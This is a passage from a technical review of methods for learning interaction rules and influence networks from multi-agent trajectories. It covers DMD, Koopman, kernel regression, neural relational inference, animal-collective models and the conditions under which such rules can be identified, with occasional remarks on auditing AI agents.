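A second experiment, with 200 nodes, 300 samples and couplings that included sines and exponentials, shows how much the time between snapshots matters. The error for a node here is the square root of the sum of squared errors in its coupling and input weights:

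| Time between snapshots | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error per node | 0.016 | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| Largest error | 0.049 | 1.72 | 6.13 |

The true weights are between 0.5 and 1.4 in size. Guessing zero for all of them, which means assuming that no node affects any other, would give a typical error of about 1.75. The method did slightly worse than this at the longest interval.

The third network had 75 simulated neurons, each with three state variables and about eight neighbours. From 500 samples, the first step produced an excellent map at a well-chosen threshold. But for the neuron with the largest error in the second step, the method had found 16 neighbours instead of 7, so at least nine were false. An auditor wouldn't have the true map to help choose the threshold.

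In all three experiments, the dictionary for the second step contained the functions that generated the data. For the neurons, it included the exact thresholds at which they respond to one another. The experiments are a fair test of whether the method can pick the right functions from the dictionary, but they don't show how it behaves when the right function is missing from it.

### Why flocks don't fit

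The formula has one term for each neighbour, and that term depends on the neighbour's state alone. A pull of 0.2(b − a) fits this format because it splits into 0.2b and −0.2a. A pull that grows with the cube of the gap doesn't:

(b − a)³ = b³ − 3ab² + 3a²b − a³

The two middle terms depend on both agents. Most swarm models have terms like these, since the strength of a pull or push usually varies with distance. In the Vicsek model, the positions of two agents also determine whether they interact at all.

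The first step might still find such a link. If a is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the term 3a²b averages to b, which a function of b can capture. The second step would then fit the wrong law to a real link. If A instead moved at the rate a × b, the first step would miss the link, because positive and negative values of a cancel for every value of b.

An analyst could add functions of pairs of agents, such as the distance between them, to the dictionary. But the distances from A to B and from A to C both depend on A's position, so they don't vary independently, and the argument that neighbours can be told apart no longer works without changes.

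Another obstacle is that Anantharaman and Mauroy start every sample from a fresh random state in which each node's value is independent of the others. Members of a flock end up with similar headings and positions, so the method can attribute part of one neighbour's influence to another, similar agent. Resetting every agent to a random state for each sample is easy in a simulation, but it would be a drastic intervention with real agents. The method also assumes fixed links, and Anantharaman and Mauroy leave changing networks to future work.

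### Splitting the operator by agent

Two models from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also give each agent its own observables. The Koopman matrix then divides into blocks, one for each ordered pair of agents.

Nandanoori, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Distributed Learning of Multi-agent Systems*, use the blocks to save computation. They fit each agent's row separately, using data from that agent and its neighbours, and set the row's blocks for all other agents to zero. They test the model on a network of oscillators and a power grid. The model is meant for prediction, and it can't discover who influences whom because the analyst has to supply the network at the start.

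Bakker (2025), in *Multi-Agent, Multi-Scale Systems with the Koopman Operator*, gets closer to measuring influence. The model treats the other agents' observables as inputs to each agent. Bakker then uses the controllability gramian, a tool from control theory, to measure how strongly changes in one agent can drive another. The model was trained on 10,000 short simulations of two coupled oscillators whose states started between −1 and 1. Over runs of 100 steps, its average errors were 0.038 for one agent and 0.034 for the other. The measured influence of agent 1 on agent 2 was 2.32, and the reverse was 1.97. This ordering matches the simulated equations, which have a larger coefficient for the coupling into agent 2, but Bakker warns against reading much into small differences. The measure also depends on how the neural network happens to scale each agent's observables.

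Bakker's model makes predictions and gives a rough measure of influence. It also computes Nash equilibria, but from costs that Bakker specified, so it doesn't infer what the agents want. Both laboratory models can represent only effects that split into one term per agent, as the couplings in Bakker's test do.

For large groups, it may be enough to model the group as a whole. *Data-driven model reduction of agent-based systems using the Koopman generator* (2020) uses simulation data to derive equations for aggregate quantities that describe a population's collective behaviour. These equations agree well with known ones when there are enough agents. They predict how the group behaves, but do not represent influence between pairs of agents.

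### Basketball

Another option is to treat the relationships between agents as the data. Fujii, Takeishi and colleagues (2020) did this for basketball players in *Physically-interpretable classification of biological network dynamics for complex collective motions*, using positions recorded 25 times a second. For every frame, they made a table of scores for how close each player was to every other player and to the ring. The score is near 1 for players who are almost touching and falls to 0.5 at 1.5 metres. Their method, Graph DMD, finds patterns in how this table changes. Each pattern has a frequency and shows which pairs move closer and farther apart at that frequency.

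They labelled 319 attacks by hand and used 289 of them to train and test a classifier on these patterns. It distinguished zone defence, in which players guard areas, from person-to-person defence with 78.5% accuracy. It also recognised attacks in which a player blocks a defender's path for a teammate, with 80.9% accuracy. Plain DMD scored 76.5% and 79.4% on the same tasks, and a simple summary of the average, highest and lowest closeness scored 75.6% and 74.5%. The advantage over plain DMD on the defence task wasn't statistically significant.

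Graph DMD yields only a classification of attacks here. Fujii and colleagues interpret a strong pattern between nearby defenders as a sign that players in a zone defence adjust to their teammates. That may be true, but two defenders who both watched the ball and ignored each other could produce a similar pattern. Closeness is also symmetric, so the table can't show who is following whom. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that the method extracts a game's true dynamics, and relied partly on how well it classified attacks.

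### Testing influence by forecasting

If one agent influences another, knowing the first agent's state should usually help to predict the second's. Researchers call this Granger causality. *NeuroKoopman Dynamic Causal Discovery* (Adesunkanmi, Pokuri and Kumar, 2024) tests for it between all pairs of variables at once. A neural network turns each variable into its own set of observables, and a penalty pushes whole blocks of the matrix to zero. A zero block means that one variable doesn't help to predict another, so the nonzero blocks show influence in this predictive sense. A second network converts the observables back into the original variables. Because that conversion is nonlinear, it can capture some effects that don't split into one term per variable.

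*Deep Koopman operator framework for causal discovery in nonlinear dynamical systems* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2025) presents Kausal, a method that fits one model using only the supposed effect and another using the supposed cause as well. It measures influence as the first model's forecast error minus the second's. The observables in the second model can depend on cause and effect together, so the method can handle a pull that varies with distance. The paper cites a theorem by Rupe and colleagues (2024) showing that, for the exact Koopman operator, influence between observables is equivalent to influence between the underlying states.

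In a test on two oscillators, one of which drove the other, Kausal detected influence in the true direction (p = 0.01) and none in reverse (p = 1.00). Of two established methods, PCMCI+ found neither direction significant, and VARLiNGAM found influence both ways. Kausal was also tested on two quantities spread over a 16 × 16 grid, again with one driving the other. It detected only the true direction when it used learned observables (p = 0.03, against 0.23 in reverse), but it detected influence both ways when it used a standard fixed dictionary of observables (p = 0.03 for each). In ocean data, its estimate of how surface temperature affects the depth of the warm layer rose during major El Niño events, including those of 1982–83 and 1997–98.

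Kausal estimates influence for only one suspected cause and effect at a time. The analyst has to choose each pair beforehand, and Nathaniel and colleagues leave mapping a whole network to future work. If the models leave out a third agent that drives both members of a pair, one member could also look like the cause of the other.

Kausal can also miss real influence. When A and B approach each other from 0 and 10, as in the first example, A's next position is 0.6 times its current position plus 2, so a model without B's position predicts A perfectly. Adding B can't reduce an error of zero, so Kausal would report no influence even though A is following B. Adding runs with a different midpoint would correct this, because the same formula wouldn't predict A's movements in those runs.

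## What other methods learn interaction rules?

DMD and most Koopman methods give every agent its own weights, so data about one agent don't improve the model of another. This wastes data if all the agents follow the same rule. For example, if the pull between two agents depends only on the distance between them, every pair at every moment provides information about the same curve of pull against distance. Most alternatives to DMD assume some kind of shared rule.

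### One curve for every pair

Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, assume that agent i moves at the velocity

dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|) (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where N is the number of agents and xⱼ − xᵢ is the displacement from agent i to agent j. The function φ is the interaction kernel. It gives the strength of the pull at each distance, and a negative value means a push. The task is to find φ without assuming a formula for it.

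Nobody can measure φ directly, because each agent's velocity mixes the pulls of all the others. Suppose three agents at 0, 1 and 3 on a line are moving at velocities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. We can approximate the kernel with two unknown numbers, p for distances below 1.5 and q for longer ones. The equation then gives

(p + 3q) / 3 = 0.5

(−p + 2q) / 3 = 0

(−3q − 2q) / 3 = −0.5

The last line gives q = 0.3, and the first then gives p = 0.6. These values also satisfy the second line. The middle agent stands still although both neighbours pull on it.

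Real applications divide the distances into many more intervals and use least squares to fit the values to all the recorded velocities. The number of unknowns doesn't depend on the number of agents. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions (the next section covers when they hold), the error shrinks with more recordings as quickly as if the kernel could be measured directly. In their test on particles that repel at short range and attract at long range, ten times as many recordings reduced the error by a factor of about 2.3, compared with the predicted 2.5 or so.

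The true kernel was known in all the experiments. For the particles, the estimated kernel had an average error of about 7%, with common distances weighted more heavily. The error was 16% for a model of opinions, in which people move toward others whose views are close enough to their own. The opinion test used 50 runs of 10 agents, with 200 snapshots each.

A kernel learned from one group can also predict a larger one. Lu and colleagues used the opinion kernel to simulate 40 agents instead of 10. Opinions started on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest error in the predicted opinions averaged 0.07 during the prediction period, compared with 0.05 for new groups of 10.

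The method depends on assuming the right form of equation, but a wrong assumption can show up as poor predictions. Lu and colleagues simulated one system in which pulls set the agents' velocities and another in which pulls set their accelerations, then fitted both types of model to each system. The prediction errors were 0.01 and 0.2 with the correct type, and 1.6 and 1.7 with the wrong one.

### When nobody records who met whom

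In Lu and colleagues' model, each agent responds to all the others at once and moves without randomness. *Discovery of interaction and diffusion kernels in particle-to-mean-field multi-agent systems* (Albi, Alla and Calzola, 2026) covers agents that interact in random pairs. At each time step, an agent meets one randomly chosen partner, moves toward or away from it, and receives a random shock whose size can depend on the distance between them. The data include every agent's position but not who met whom.

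Shocks cancel out on average, so the method uses the average movement to estimate the strength of the pull. Squared shocks don't cancel, so it uses the average squared movement to estimate the size of the shocks. If the pairs are known, least squares can recover both curves. In a test with 100,000 agents, Albi and colleagues recovered the pull with 1.5% error from 20 snapshots and the shocks with 3.7% error from 10 snapshots.

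If the data don't show which agents interacted, Albi and colleagues replace the unknown partner with an average over possible partners. One version draws partners at random many times, fits a kernel to each set of draws, simulates the result, and gives more weight to kernels whose simulations match the data better. The other makes a histogram of all the agents' positions and uses it to calculate their average pull. Albi and colleagues report that both versions recovered the kernels accurately, and about equally well, in simulations with known rules.

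This method learns the rule that governs meetings without identifying which agents met. It assumes that each agent is equally likely to meet any other. If agents mostly met the same few partners, the learned kernel would be wrong, because the method averages over all agents.

### Choosing terms from a list

Sparse regression can learn rules that aren't functions of distance. The analyst lists terms that might appear in the rule, fits a weight for each by least squares, sets the smallest weights to zero and fits the rest again. In the earlier example, agent B's next position was 0.8b + 0.3a². Given varied enough data and the candidates 1, a, b, a², ab and b², sparse regression should keep only b and a². The result is a readable formula. The best-known version is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics).

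Sparse regression uses a calculation similar to extended DMD's, but it has to predict only the agents' next movements, while extended DMD has to predict the next value of every term on the list. For sparse regression, it therefore doesn't matter if those next values depend on terms that aren't on the list.

The list of terms is as much of a problem as it is for extended DMD. Lu and colleagues object that people usually don't know which terms to include for complex agents, and that the list grows very quickly with the number of agents. A kernel avoids this growth because all pairs of agents share the same one. Lu and colleagues' opinion model needed 200 unknowns and would need the same number for a thousand agents.

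### Inferring who is connected

Sometimes the agents share a law but not all pairs interact. For this case, *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) trains two neural networks together to predict the objects' movements more accurately. The first uses a recording to assign each pair of objects to one of a few types, which have no predefined meaning. The second predicts the movements from these types, using a separate small network for each type.

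The second network could predict one step ahead well without using the types, because objects barely change course in such a short time. Kipf and colleagues therefore train it to predict ten steps at a time.

They tested the method on simulations in which every pair was equally likely to be of either type. In one, some pairs of particles were connected by springs and others weren't. In another, charged particles either attracted or repelled each other. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, and the last column is for a network given the correct types during training.

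| System | Correlating the paths | Neural relational inference | Trained with correct types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 5 objects | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Springs, 10 objects | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charges, 5 objects | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Charges, 10 objects | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators, 5 objects | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Oscillators, 10 objects | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

Kipf and colleagues' method predicted the movements of five charged particles almost as well as a model given each pair's true interaction type, even though it misclassified nearly a fifth of the pairs. They explain that distant particles hardly affect each other, so misclassifying those pairs barely changes the predictions. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that every inferred link is right.

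These results took 50,000 training simulations per system. An auditor with recordings of only one group would have far fewer examples for learning what a link looks like.

Kipf and colleagues also applied the method to about 10,000 four-second basketball plays, each involving four players and the ball. It separated the ball and the player holding it from the other three players, which makes sense. But its predictions were no better than those of a version that linked all the players and the ball to one another, and nobody knows the true links, so there is little evidence that the ones it found are correct.

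The original method assumes that a pair's type stays the same throughout a training example. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes a later version, dynamic neural relational inference, which infers the types at every step from past states. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (2019) points out that the original method is also limited because the number of types grows exponentially with the number of independent interactions that can each be present or absent, so three interactions need eight types and ten need 1,024.

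### Fish that pay attention to one another

For real animals, researchers usually know neither the law nor the links. Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, used nine ten-minute videos of groups of 60, 80 or 100 young zebrafish. They trained a network to predict whether a fish would turn left or right within the next second, based on its own motion and that of its 25 nearest neighbours. The network calculates a score

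z = Σᵢ Πᵢ Wᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

where Πᵢ is how strongly neighbour i favours a right turn and Wᵢ is how much attention that neighbour gets. A positive z predicts a right turn and a negative one a left turn. Π and W are both neural networks, but each has only a few inputs, such as the neighbour's position and speed, so researchers can plot what it does.

For turns of between 20 and 160 degrees, the prediction was right about 85% of the time. A model that used only the fish's own motion reached 60%, but social interaction may not explain the whole 25-point difference. Heras and colleagues also trained the network on shuffled data, in which they had shifted each fish's path in time so that its apparent neighbours weren't really there. This version still reached 70.3%, possibly because even the shuffled neighbours' positions contain information about where the walls are. In the original model, fish seemed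 to turn the opposite way from neighbours five to seven body lengths behind them. The same pattern appeared in the shuffled data, and Heras and colleagues attribute it to the walls.

The other patterns mostly disappeared when they shuffled the data. Fish avoided slow neighbours nearby, approached slow ones farther away, and aligned with fast ones. In groups of 100, about 17 neighbours influenced a fish at a given moment, and about five of them were important. In a follow-up, *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives using deep learning tools* (2023), Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues trained some fish to swim toward a light for food and studied how untrained fish followed them. The untrained fish gave the most weight to neighbours in front, particularly fast ones.

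Heras and colleagues tested the method on simulated fish that avoid neighbours in an inner zone, align with those in a middle zone and approach those in an outer zone. The network recovered the zones even when the researchers changed the zones' shapes. It also recovered the average number of interacting neighbours for limits of 3 to 23 neighbours.

### Building in what biologists know

*Learning interaction rules from multi-animal trajectories via augmented behavioral models* (Fujii, Takeishi and colleagues, 2021) builds some theory of animal movement into the network. The model predicts an animal's next state as a weighted sum of its own and the others' recent states. Each weight is a number between −1 and 1, which shows whether the animal is approaching or avoiding, multiplied by a positive number for the strength. Neural networks calculate both numbers from the current situation, so the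 weights can change from moment to moment.

The method also uses the theory in a penalty. An animal that isn't interacting with anyone should keep going straight, so when an animal goes straight, the penalty pushes its weights for the others toward zero. This should remove many false links, but it can also remove true ones. For example, a fish between two neighbours that pull equally hard in opposite directions would also go straight, like the middle agent in the three-agent example.

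On synthetic data, the method outperformed several others that test for Granger causality. Fujii and colleagues then applied it to mice, flies, birds and bats, whose true interaction rules are unknown.

### Are pairs enough?

Using a kernel means assuming that the effect of two neighbours is the sum of their separate effects. This isn't true even of the Vicsek model. Suppose an agent is heading at 0° and its only neighbour at 30°. The agent turns by 15°, to the average. A second neighbour heading at 0° would cause no turn on its own, so the separate effects add up to 15°, but with both present the agent turns by only about 10°. Lu and colleagues write that the Vicsek model would fit their framework perfectly, but they didn't test it, and their equation always divides by the same number, however many neighbours are in range.

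*Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories* (Gutleb, 2026) tests how much such effects matter. Its method, dACE, adapts a technique for modelling forces between atoms. It splits an agent's acceleration into a 1-body term that depends on the agent alone, a 2-body term that sums the effects of single neighbours, a 3-body term that sums the extra effects of pairs of neighbours, and so on. In the Vicsek example, the missing 5° would belong to the 3-body term. Each term is a weighted sum of functions of the neighbours' positions and velocities, so least squares can find all the weights. The model also guarantees that rotating the whole group rotates the predicted accelerations with it, which is impossible for a swarmDMD matrix based only on distances.

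Gutleb trained dACE on 32 short simulations of 30 agents with known rules. When the rule was purely pairwise, dACE found practically no 3-body or 4-body effects. When the rule combined effects of one, two and three neighbours, the error in each term was at most about 0.2% of the typical acceleration in two dimensions and 0.4% in three. A version limited to pairs failed on this rule. On a simpler rule with only 3-body effects added, it distorted the pair interaction to compensate for the missing term, so a pair kernel estimated from such a group could look sensible but be wrong at every distance.

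These tests suited the method because the rules were smooth and the data were free of noise. Its errors were large for two classic flocking models with sharp boundaries between zones. The public version of Heras and colleagues' network, SocialNet, did slightly better on those two but still had large errors. This doesn't contradict SocialNet's original tests on simulated fish, because they mainly checked whether the network found the right zones, which is easier than finding exactly how strongly an agent responds.

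Gutleb then applied dACE to real golden shiners, and including the 3-body term improved predictions in all ten trials. As neighbourhoods got denser, the sum of the pair effects kept growing, but the 3-body term increasingly opposed it, so the total response levelled off. Pairwise rules therefore don't seem to be enough to describe how these fish interact. However, a shiner might not be responding to specific pairs of neighbours, since a limit on how strongly it can respond to a crowd would produce much the same pattern.

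### Good predictions can hide bad rules

Gutleb also gave simulated agents a drive unrelated to their neighbours, such as bursts of swimming. Models that could use an agent's past acceleration explained several times more of the variation in its next move, but their estimates of the interaction became worse than assuming no interaction at all. An agent's past predicts its next move well and is also correlated with what its neighbours are doing, so a model can attribute part of the neighbours' effect to the agent's past.

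Gutleb's solution is to fit the interactions first and use the agent's past only to explain what is left. This kept the estimated interactions unchanged and still gave most of the improvement in prediction. But when the interactions and the agent's past could both explain a movement, this method favours the interactions.

Interactions explained little of the real fish's movements. For zebrafish, a fish's own motion explained 10.5% of the variation in acceleration, and adding its neighbours raised this to 11.9%. For shiners, the figures were 9.4% and 11.0%. A model could therefore get the interactions completely wrong and lose less than two percentage points of explained variation.

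Since nobody knows the true rule for fish, Gutleb fitted each model separately to two halves of the data and compared the two resulting rules. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. With 1,000 samples in each half, the difference between SocialNet's two rules was larger than the rules themselves, while dACE's two rules differed far less. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right, though, because a wall could bias both in the same way.

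### Comparison with DMD

| Method | What it returns | Data in a main test | Other group sizes | Check against known rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swarmDMD | A weight for every agent and measurement | About 50 steps of one flock of 50 | Impossible without refitting | None for the weights |
| Kernel regression (Lu and colleagues) | A curve of pull against distance | 50 runs of 10 agents | Worked with four times as many agents | Errors of 7% and 16% |
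| Neural relational inference (Kipf and colleagues) | A type for every pair | 50,000 simulations of 5 or 10 objects | Possible | 71% to 99.9% of pairs correct |
| Attention network (Heras and colleagues) | Maps of responses and attention | Nine ten-minute videos | Similar maps for 60, 80 and 100 fish | Recovered the zones in simulations |
| dACE (Gutleb) | Separate terms for one, two or three neighbours | 32 short runs of 30 agents | Predicted held-out groups of shiners | Errors up to 0.4% for smooth rules, large for abrupt ones |

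DMD needs the least data to produce an answer, but with so little data many different matrices fit equally well. It also doesn't assume that agents are alike, which is useful to an auditor who may be looking for one unusual agent. A shared kernel would blend that agent's behaviour into the average. Lu and colleagues' method can fit separate kernels for different kinds of agents, such as predators and prey, but the analyst has to say in advance which agents belong to which kind.

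An auditor could instead fit one rule to the whole group and look for agents whose movements it predicts badly. Those agents might be following a different rule, or they might be in situations where the rule predicts any agent's movements badly.

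## When do trajectories leave the interaction rule undetermined?

Start agents A and B at −5 and 5 instead of 0 and 10, and let each again move a fifth of the way toward the other at every step. The snapshots are (−5, 5), (−3, 3), (−1.8, 1.8) and so on, each 0.6 times the one before. DMD recovered the rule from the run that started at 0 and 10, but it can't do so here. Agent A's weights a and b have to satisfy

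−5a + 5b = −3

−3a + 3b = −1.8

and the second equation is just the first multiplied by 0.6. Any weights with a − b = 0.6 will do. Here are three choices (B's weights mirror A's):

| Matrix | A's weight on itself | A's weight on B | What A appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0.8 | 0.2 | Approach B |
| 0.6 times the identity | 0.6 | 0 | Head for 0 and ignore B |
| Smallest entries | 0.3 | −0.3 | Head for 0 while avoiding B |

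All three reproduce this run perfectly, however long it lasts. DMD returns the last one because it breaks ties in favour of small entries, and so it misidentifies mutual attraction as avoidance.

This problem is called rank deficiency. The snapshots all lie on one line through zero, so they give only one independent observation, but A's row has two unknown weights. Recording more steps of the same run doesn't add another independent observation.

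The new run is the old one with the origin shifted by 5. DMD got the right answer on the old run only because it has no constant term, so it couldn't represent a destination at 5. It can represent a destination at 0, which needs no constant. If we add a constant to the snapshots, as an analyst should when agents might have destinations, the old run from 0 and 10 becomes ambiguous too.

A run with a different midpoint would show whether A is following B or heading for 0. If A starts at 0 and B at 5, A moves to 1 if it is following B and stays put if its destination is 0. But if the midpoint changes only slightly, the difference may be too small to measure. From −4.99 and 5.01, A would move to −2.99 if it were following B and to −2.994 if it were heading for 0, and a single step measured to the nearest 0.01 couldn't tell these apart.

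### When the pulls of neighbours cancel

Kernel regression fits one curve of pull against distance, called the kernel, for all pairs. It avoids this ambiguity because its equation has no term for destinations. From the run that starts at −5 and 5, it would correctly measure the pull at distances of 10, 6, 3.6 and so on. In larger groups, however, two different kernels can produce the same movements because the pulls of several neighbours can cancel.

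Suppose three agents are at −1, 0 and 1, and let φ(r) be the pull between two agents at distance r. (Lu and colleagues instead multiply their kernel by the distance to get the pull.) The middle agent stays still, the left agent moves right at speed (φ(1) + φ(2))/3, and the right agent moves left equally fast. These velocities determine the sum of φ(1) and φ(2) but neither value alone, so an estimate of φ that is too high by 1 at distance 1 and too low by 1 at distance 2 fits perfectly. Adding a snapshot with agents at 0, 1 and 3 would expose the error, because the middle agent's velocity there depends on φ(2) − φ(1).

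A coercivity condition rules out such cancellations. *Inferring Interaction Rules From Observations of Evolutive Systems I* (2016) is an early paper that uses one, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles*, work out how it relates to identifiability. Let h(r) be the error in a candidate kernel at distance r. The candidate gives agent 1 a false pull h(r₁₂) toward agent 2 and a false pull h(r₁₃) toward agent 3, with an angle θ between them. The condition is that some positive constant c satisfies

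avg[h(r₁₂) h(r₁₃) cos θ] ≥ c × avg[h(r₁₂)²]

for every error h that the analyst's family of curves allows. The averages run over the whole recording period and over all possible runs. The left side is positive if the false pulls tend to reinforce each other and negative if they tend to cancel, so the condition requires them to reinforce each other by at least a fixed fraction of their size.

To see why this is enough, add up all the false pulls on one agent in a group of N. The average square of the total is

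(N − 1)/N² × (avg[h(r₁₂)²] + (N − 2) × avg[h(r₁₂) h(r₁₃) cos θ])

and the candidate can match the true kernel on unlimited data only if this is zero. For the agents at −1, 0 and 1, averaging over all three gives 1 for the first average and −1 for the second, so with N = 3 the total is exactly zero. In small groups the condition is stricter than it needs to be, since some cancelling is harmless if the first term outweighs it. As N grows, the second term dominates, and Li and colleagues prove that the condition becomes necessary in the limit.

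They prove that the condition holds for linear systems, where the pull is proportional to distance, if the starting positions follow a Gaussian distribution. They also prove it for some nonlinear systems of three agents. Li and Lu (2020), in *On the coercivity condition in the learning of interacting particle systems*, extend the nonlinear result to any number of agents. Their main family of kernels comes from potentials of the form (a + rᵖ)^q, with 1 < p ≤ 2, q ≤ 1 and pq > 1. Agents in this family attract each other at every distance, so it excludes flocks whose members repel at close range or ignore each other beyond some radius. Li and Lu also require either that the agents' relative positions have reached a steady distribution, or that the recording is long and the candidate kernels meet some extra restrictions.

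Less is known about more complicated groups. *Data-driven Learning of Interaction Laws in Multispecies Particle Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2025) conjectures that the condition generally holds for several kinds of agents if their starting positions are varied enough. *Learning Theory for Inferring Interaction Kernels in Second-Order Interacting Agent Systems* (Miller, Tang and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that respond to both the positions and the velocities of their neighbours. Its theory can't conclusively show that the position and velocity kernels are separately learnable, although fitting them together worked well in simulations. If the links between agents are also unknown, doubling the strength of every link and halving the kernel gives the same trajectories. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) therefore fixes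 the scale of the links into each agent before stating a joint condition for the links, the interaction and each agent's own behaviour.

An analyst can check the condition numerically, because c is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the least-squares matrix. But c typically shrinks toward zero as the analyst allows more detailed curves. Passing the check also does not guarantee anything about the interaction rule at distances that never occur in the data.

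### Groups that have settled

Once a group comes to rest, every velocity is zero, so a kernel of zero fits the data perfectly, as does the true kernel multiplied by any number. For example, two agents that repel each other at distances below 2 and attract each other at greater distances always stop at distance 2. A snapshot of them at rest shows only that φ(2) = 0. A flock that travels in formation at constant velocity poses the same problem if its interaction rule sets accelerations, because these are all zero.

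This is consistent with the proofs that assume a steady distribution, because the groups in those proofs are steady only in a statistical sense. Noise keeps pushing the agents out of position, and how they drift back shows how strong the pull is at many different distances.

Larger groups at rest contain some information because the pulls on each agent have to balance. Each agent provides an equation, and a group that starts from different positions may settle into a different arrangement, which provides new equations. *Learning Interaction Kernels from Collective Steady States* (Hao, Maggioni and Zhong, 2026) takes one late snapshot from each of many independent runs and turns the search for the kernel into an eigenvalue problem, which excludes the zero kernel. The paper tests this method on nine kinds of simulated dynamics, including flocks and milling fish, and reports stable and accurate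 recovery. In some cases the method recovers the kernel only up to a scaling constant, which gives its shape but not its strength.

The snapshots have to come from independent runs, because a thousand snapshots of one group at rest all give the same equations. An auditor who starts recording a team of agents only after it has fallen into a routine might have the same problem.

### Surroundings, hidden agents and shared instructions

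A kernel can satisfy the coercivity condition and still be wrong if something outside the equation is moving the agents. A larger group doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each of fifty agents moves two-fifths of the way toward the group's average position at every step. The average never changes, so the agents would move the same way if they were instead drawn to a fixed landmark at that spot.

Wei and Lu (2026), in *Learning interacting particle systems from unlabeled data*, consider a more general version in which each agent responds to an external potential V, shared by all agents, and to an interaction potential averaged over the positions of the other agents. If a large group were spread out in the same way in every snapshot, this average would be a fixed function of position, and an analyst could include all of it in V. To separate the two, the arrangement of the group has to change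 while the surroundings stay the same. Wei and Lu's method estimates both potentials together, without matching agents from one snapshot to the next. They show that, under a coercivity condition, the two potentials are unique apart from constants that don't affect movement.

De Silva, Zhong and Greene (2026), in *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics*, do the same with trajectories. In the simplest version, they add an environmental force f, which depends on an agent's position, to Lu and colleagues' equation for the agent's velocity. They write f and the kernel φ as weighted sums of simple functions, each covering a small range of positions or distances, and find all the weights with one least-squares fit. A second version of the method sets accelerations instead and lets f depend on velocity. The tests used 20 runs of 10 agents with 51 snapshots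 each:

| Simulated system | Error in the kernel | Error in the environmental force |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators that synchronise | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Self-propelled particles | 12% | 3.0% |
| Cells that move toward light | 0.02% | 0.006% |

The particles' kernel has the largest error partly because it changes steeply at short distances, where there were few data. These tests also used exact velocities and accelerations. When de Silva and colleagues added 1% noise to the oscillators' positions and estimated velocities from simple differences, the results were highly inaccurate, especially for the environmental force, though smoothing the data first helped.

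Varied starting points mattered more than long or detailed recordings. When de Silva and colleagues used only one run, the errors stayed large even with more snapshots, because these covered the same small set of situations. Prior knowledge about the force helped greatly if it was right. Giving the method the correct formula for the force on the particles reduced the error in f from 3% to 0.06%. When they gave it a formula that couldn't represent the true force, it estimated the force and predicted the paths poorly.

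An analyst may not know whether there is an environmental force, so de Silva and colleagues also fit eight models with different combinations of forces. They discard any with a relative error above 25% on the training data, then test how well the others predict new runs. If several predict about equally well, they choose the simplest. This procedure picked the correct model in all four systems they tried. For the cells, a model with alignment between neighbours but no light survived the first step, with an error of 22% in the accelerations. It was ruled out in the second because it predicted new runs far worse than the correct model did.

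In a simulation of opinions, a model with an environmental force predicted slightly better than one without, even though the simulation included no such force. Choosing the simpler model gave the right answer there, but the same preference would also exclude a real force that improved predictions equally little. An auditor looking for a weak private drive would have to weigh the risk of missing it.

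The method assumes that the force is the same for all agents and depends only on an agent's own state. Private destinations would break this assumption, and so would a hidden agent that moves. De Silva and colleagues leave the theory of when f and φ are identifiable to future work.

Suppose a hidden agent, C, wanders unpredictably. Agent A always moves to where C was one step ago, and agent B moves to where C was two steps ago. B's next position is therefore always A's current position. Given enough varied data, DMD would give B a weight of 1 on A, and a Granger causality test would find that A influences B. But if someone moved A by hand, B's path would not change. More data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

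Shared instructions can be as hard to detect. If someone tells A and B before every run to meet halfway between their starting points, their paths will match those of agents that attract each other, wherever they start. Varying the starts can no longer distinguish the two cases, but a disturbance during the run can. If a gust pushes B from 3 to 5 while A is at −3, A's next position is −1.4 if it is following B and −1.8 if it is heading for the agreed spot. Random noise can therefore help an analyst, provided it moves the agents and isn't just measurement error.

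AI agents often share both instructions and surroundings. Two selling agents that each add 20% to the same supplier's price will change their prices together even if neither looks at the other's. An auditor, unlike someone studying fish, may be able to read the agents' instructions and record the supplier's price. But including the supplier's price in the model helps only if it sometimes changes independently of the competitor's price.

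### Rare behaviour

An interaction model can also predict nearly all movement correctly but miss the one behavior an auditor is looking for. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps of about equal length, and in two of them it adds an extra displacement as large as an ordinary step. A model that misses both extra displacements leaves about 2/1,000, or 0.2%, of the agent's squared movement unexplained. In a group of 50 where only this agent does it, the unexplained share is 0.004%, which nobody would notice in an average error.

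Truncation makes the model less likely to reproduce such behaviour. In swarmDMD, the analyst keeps a few patterns over time, and the fitted movements are mixtures of them. If eight patterns are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, they can typically reproduce only about 8/1,000 of the squared size of a brief event. An analyst who keeps enough patterns to account for 99% of the variation would have no reason to add another for the two extra movements. Truncation is good at removing noise for the same reason, but the calculation can't distinguish noise from rare behaviour that someone cares about.

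Fitting a kernel instead doesn't remove the problem. De Silva and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, weight errors by how often each distance occurs. If the pull is about equally strong everywhere, a kernel could be wrong by 100% at distances that account for one pair in 10,000 and have an overall error of only 1%. An agent might behave differently at those distances, for example when it is far from all the others.

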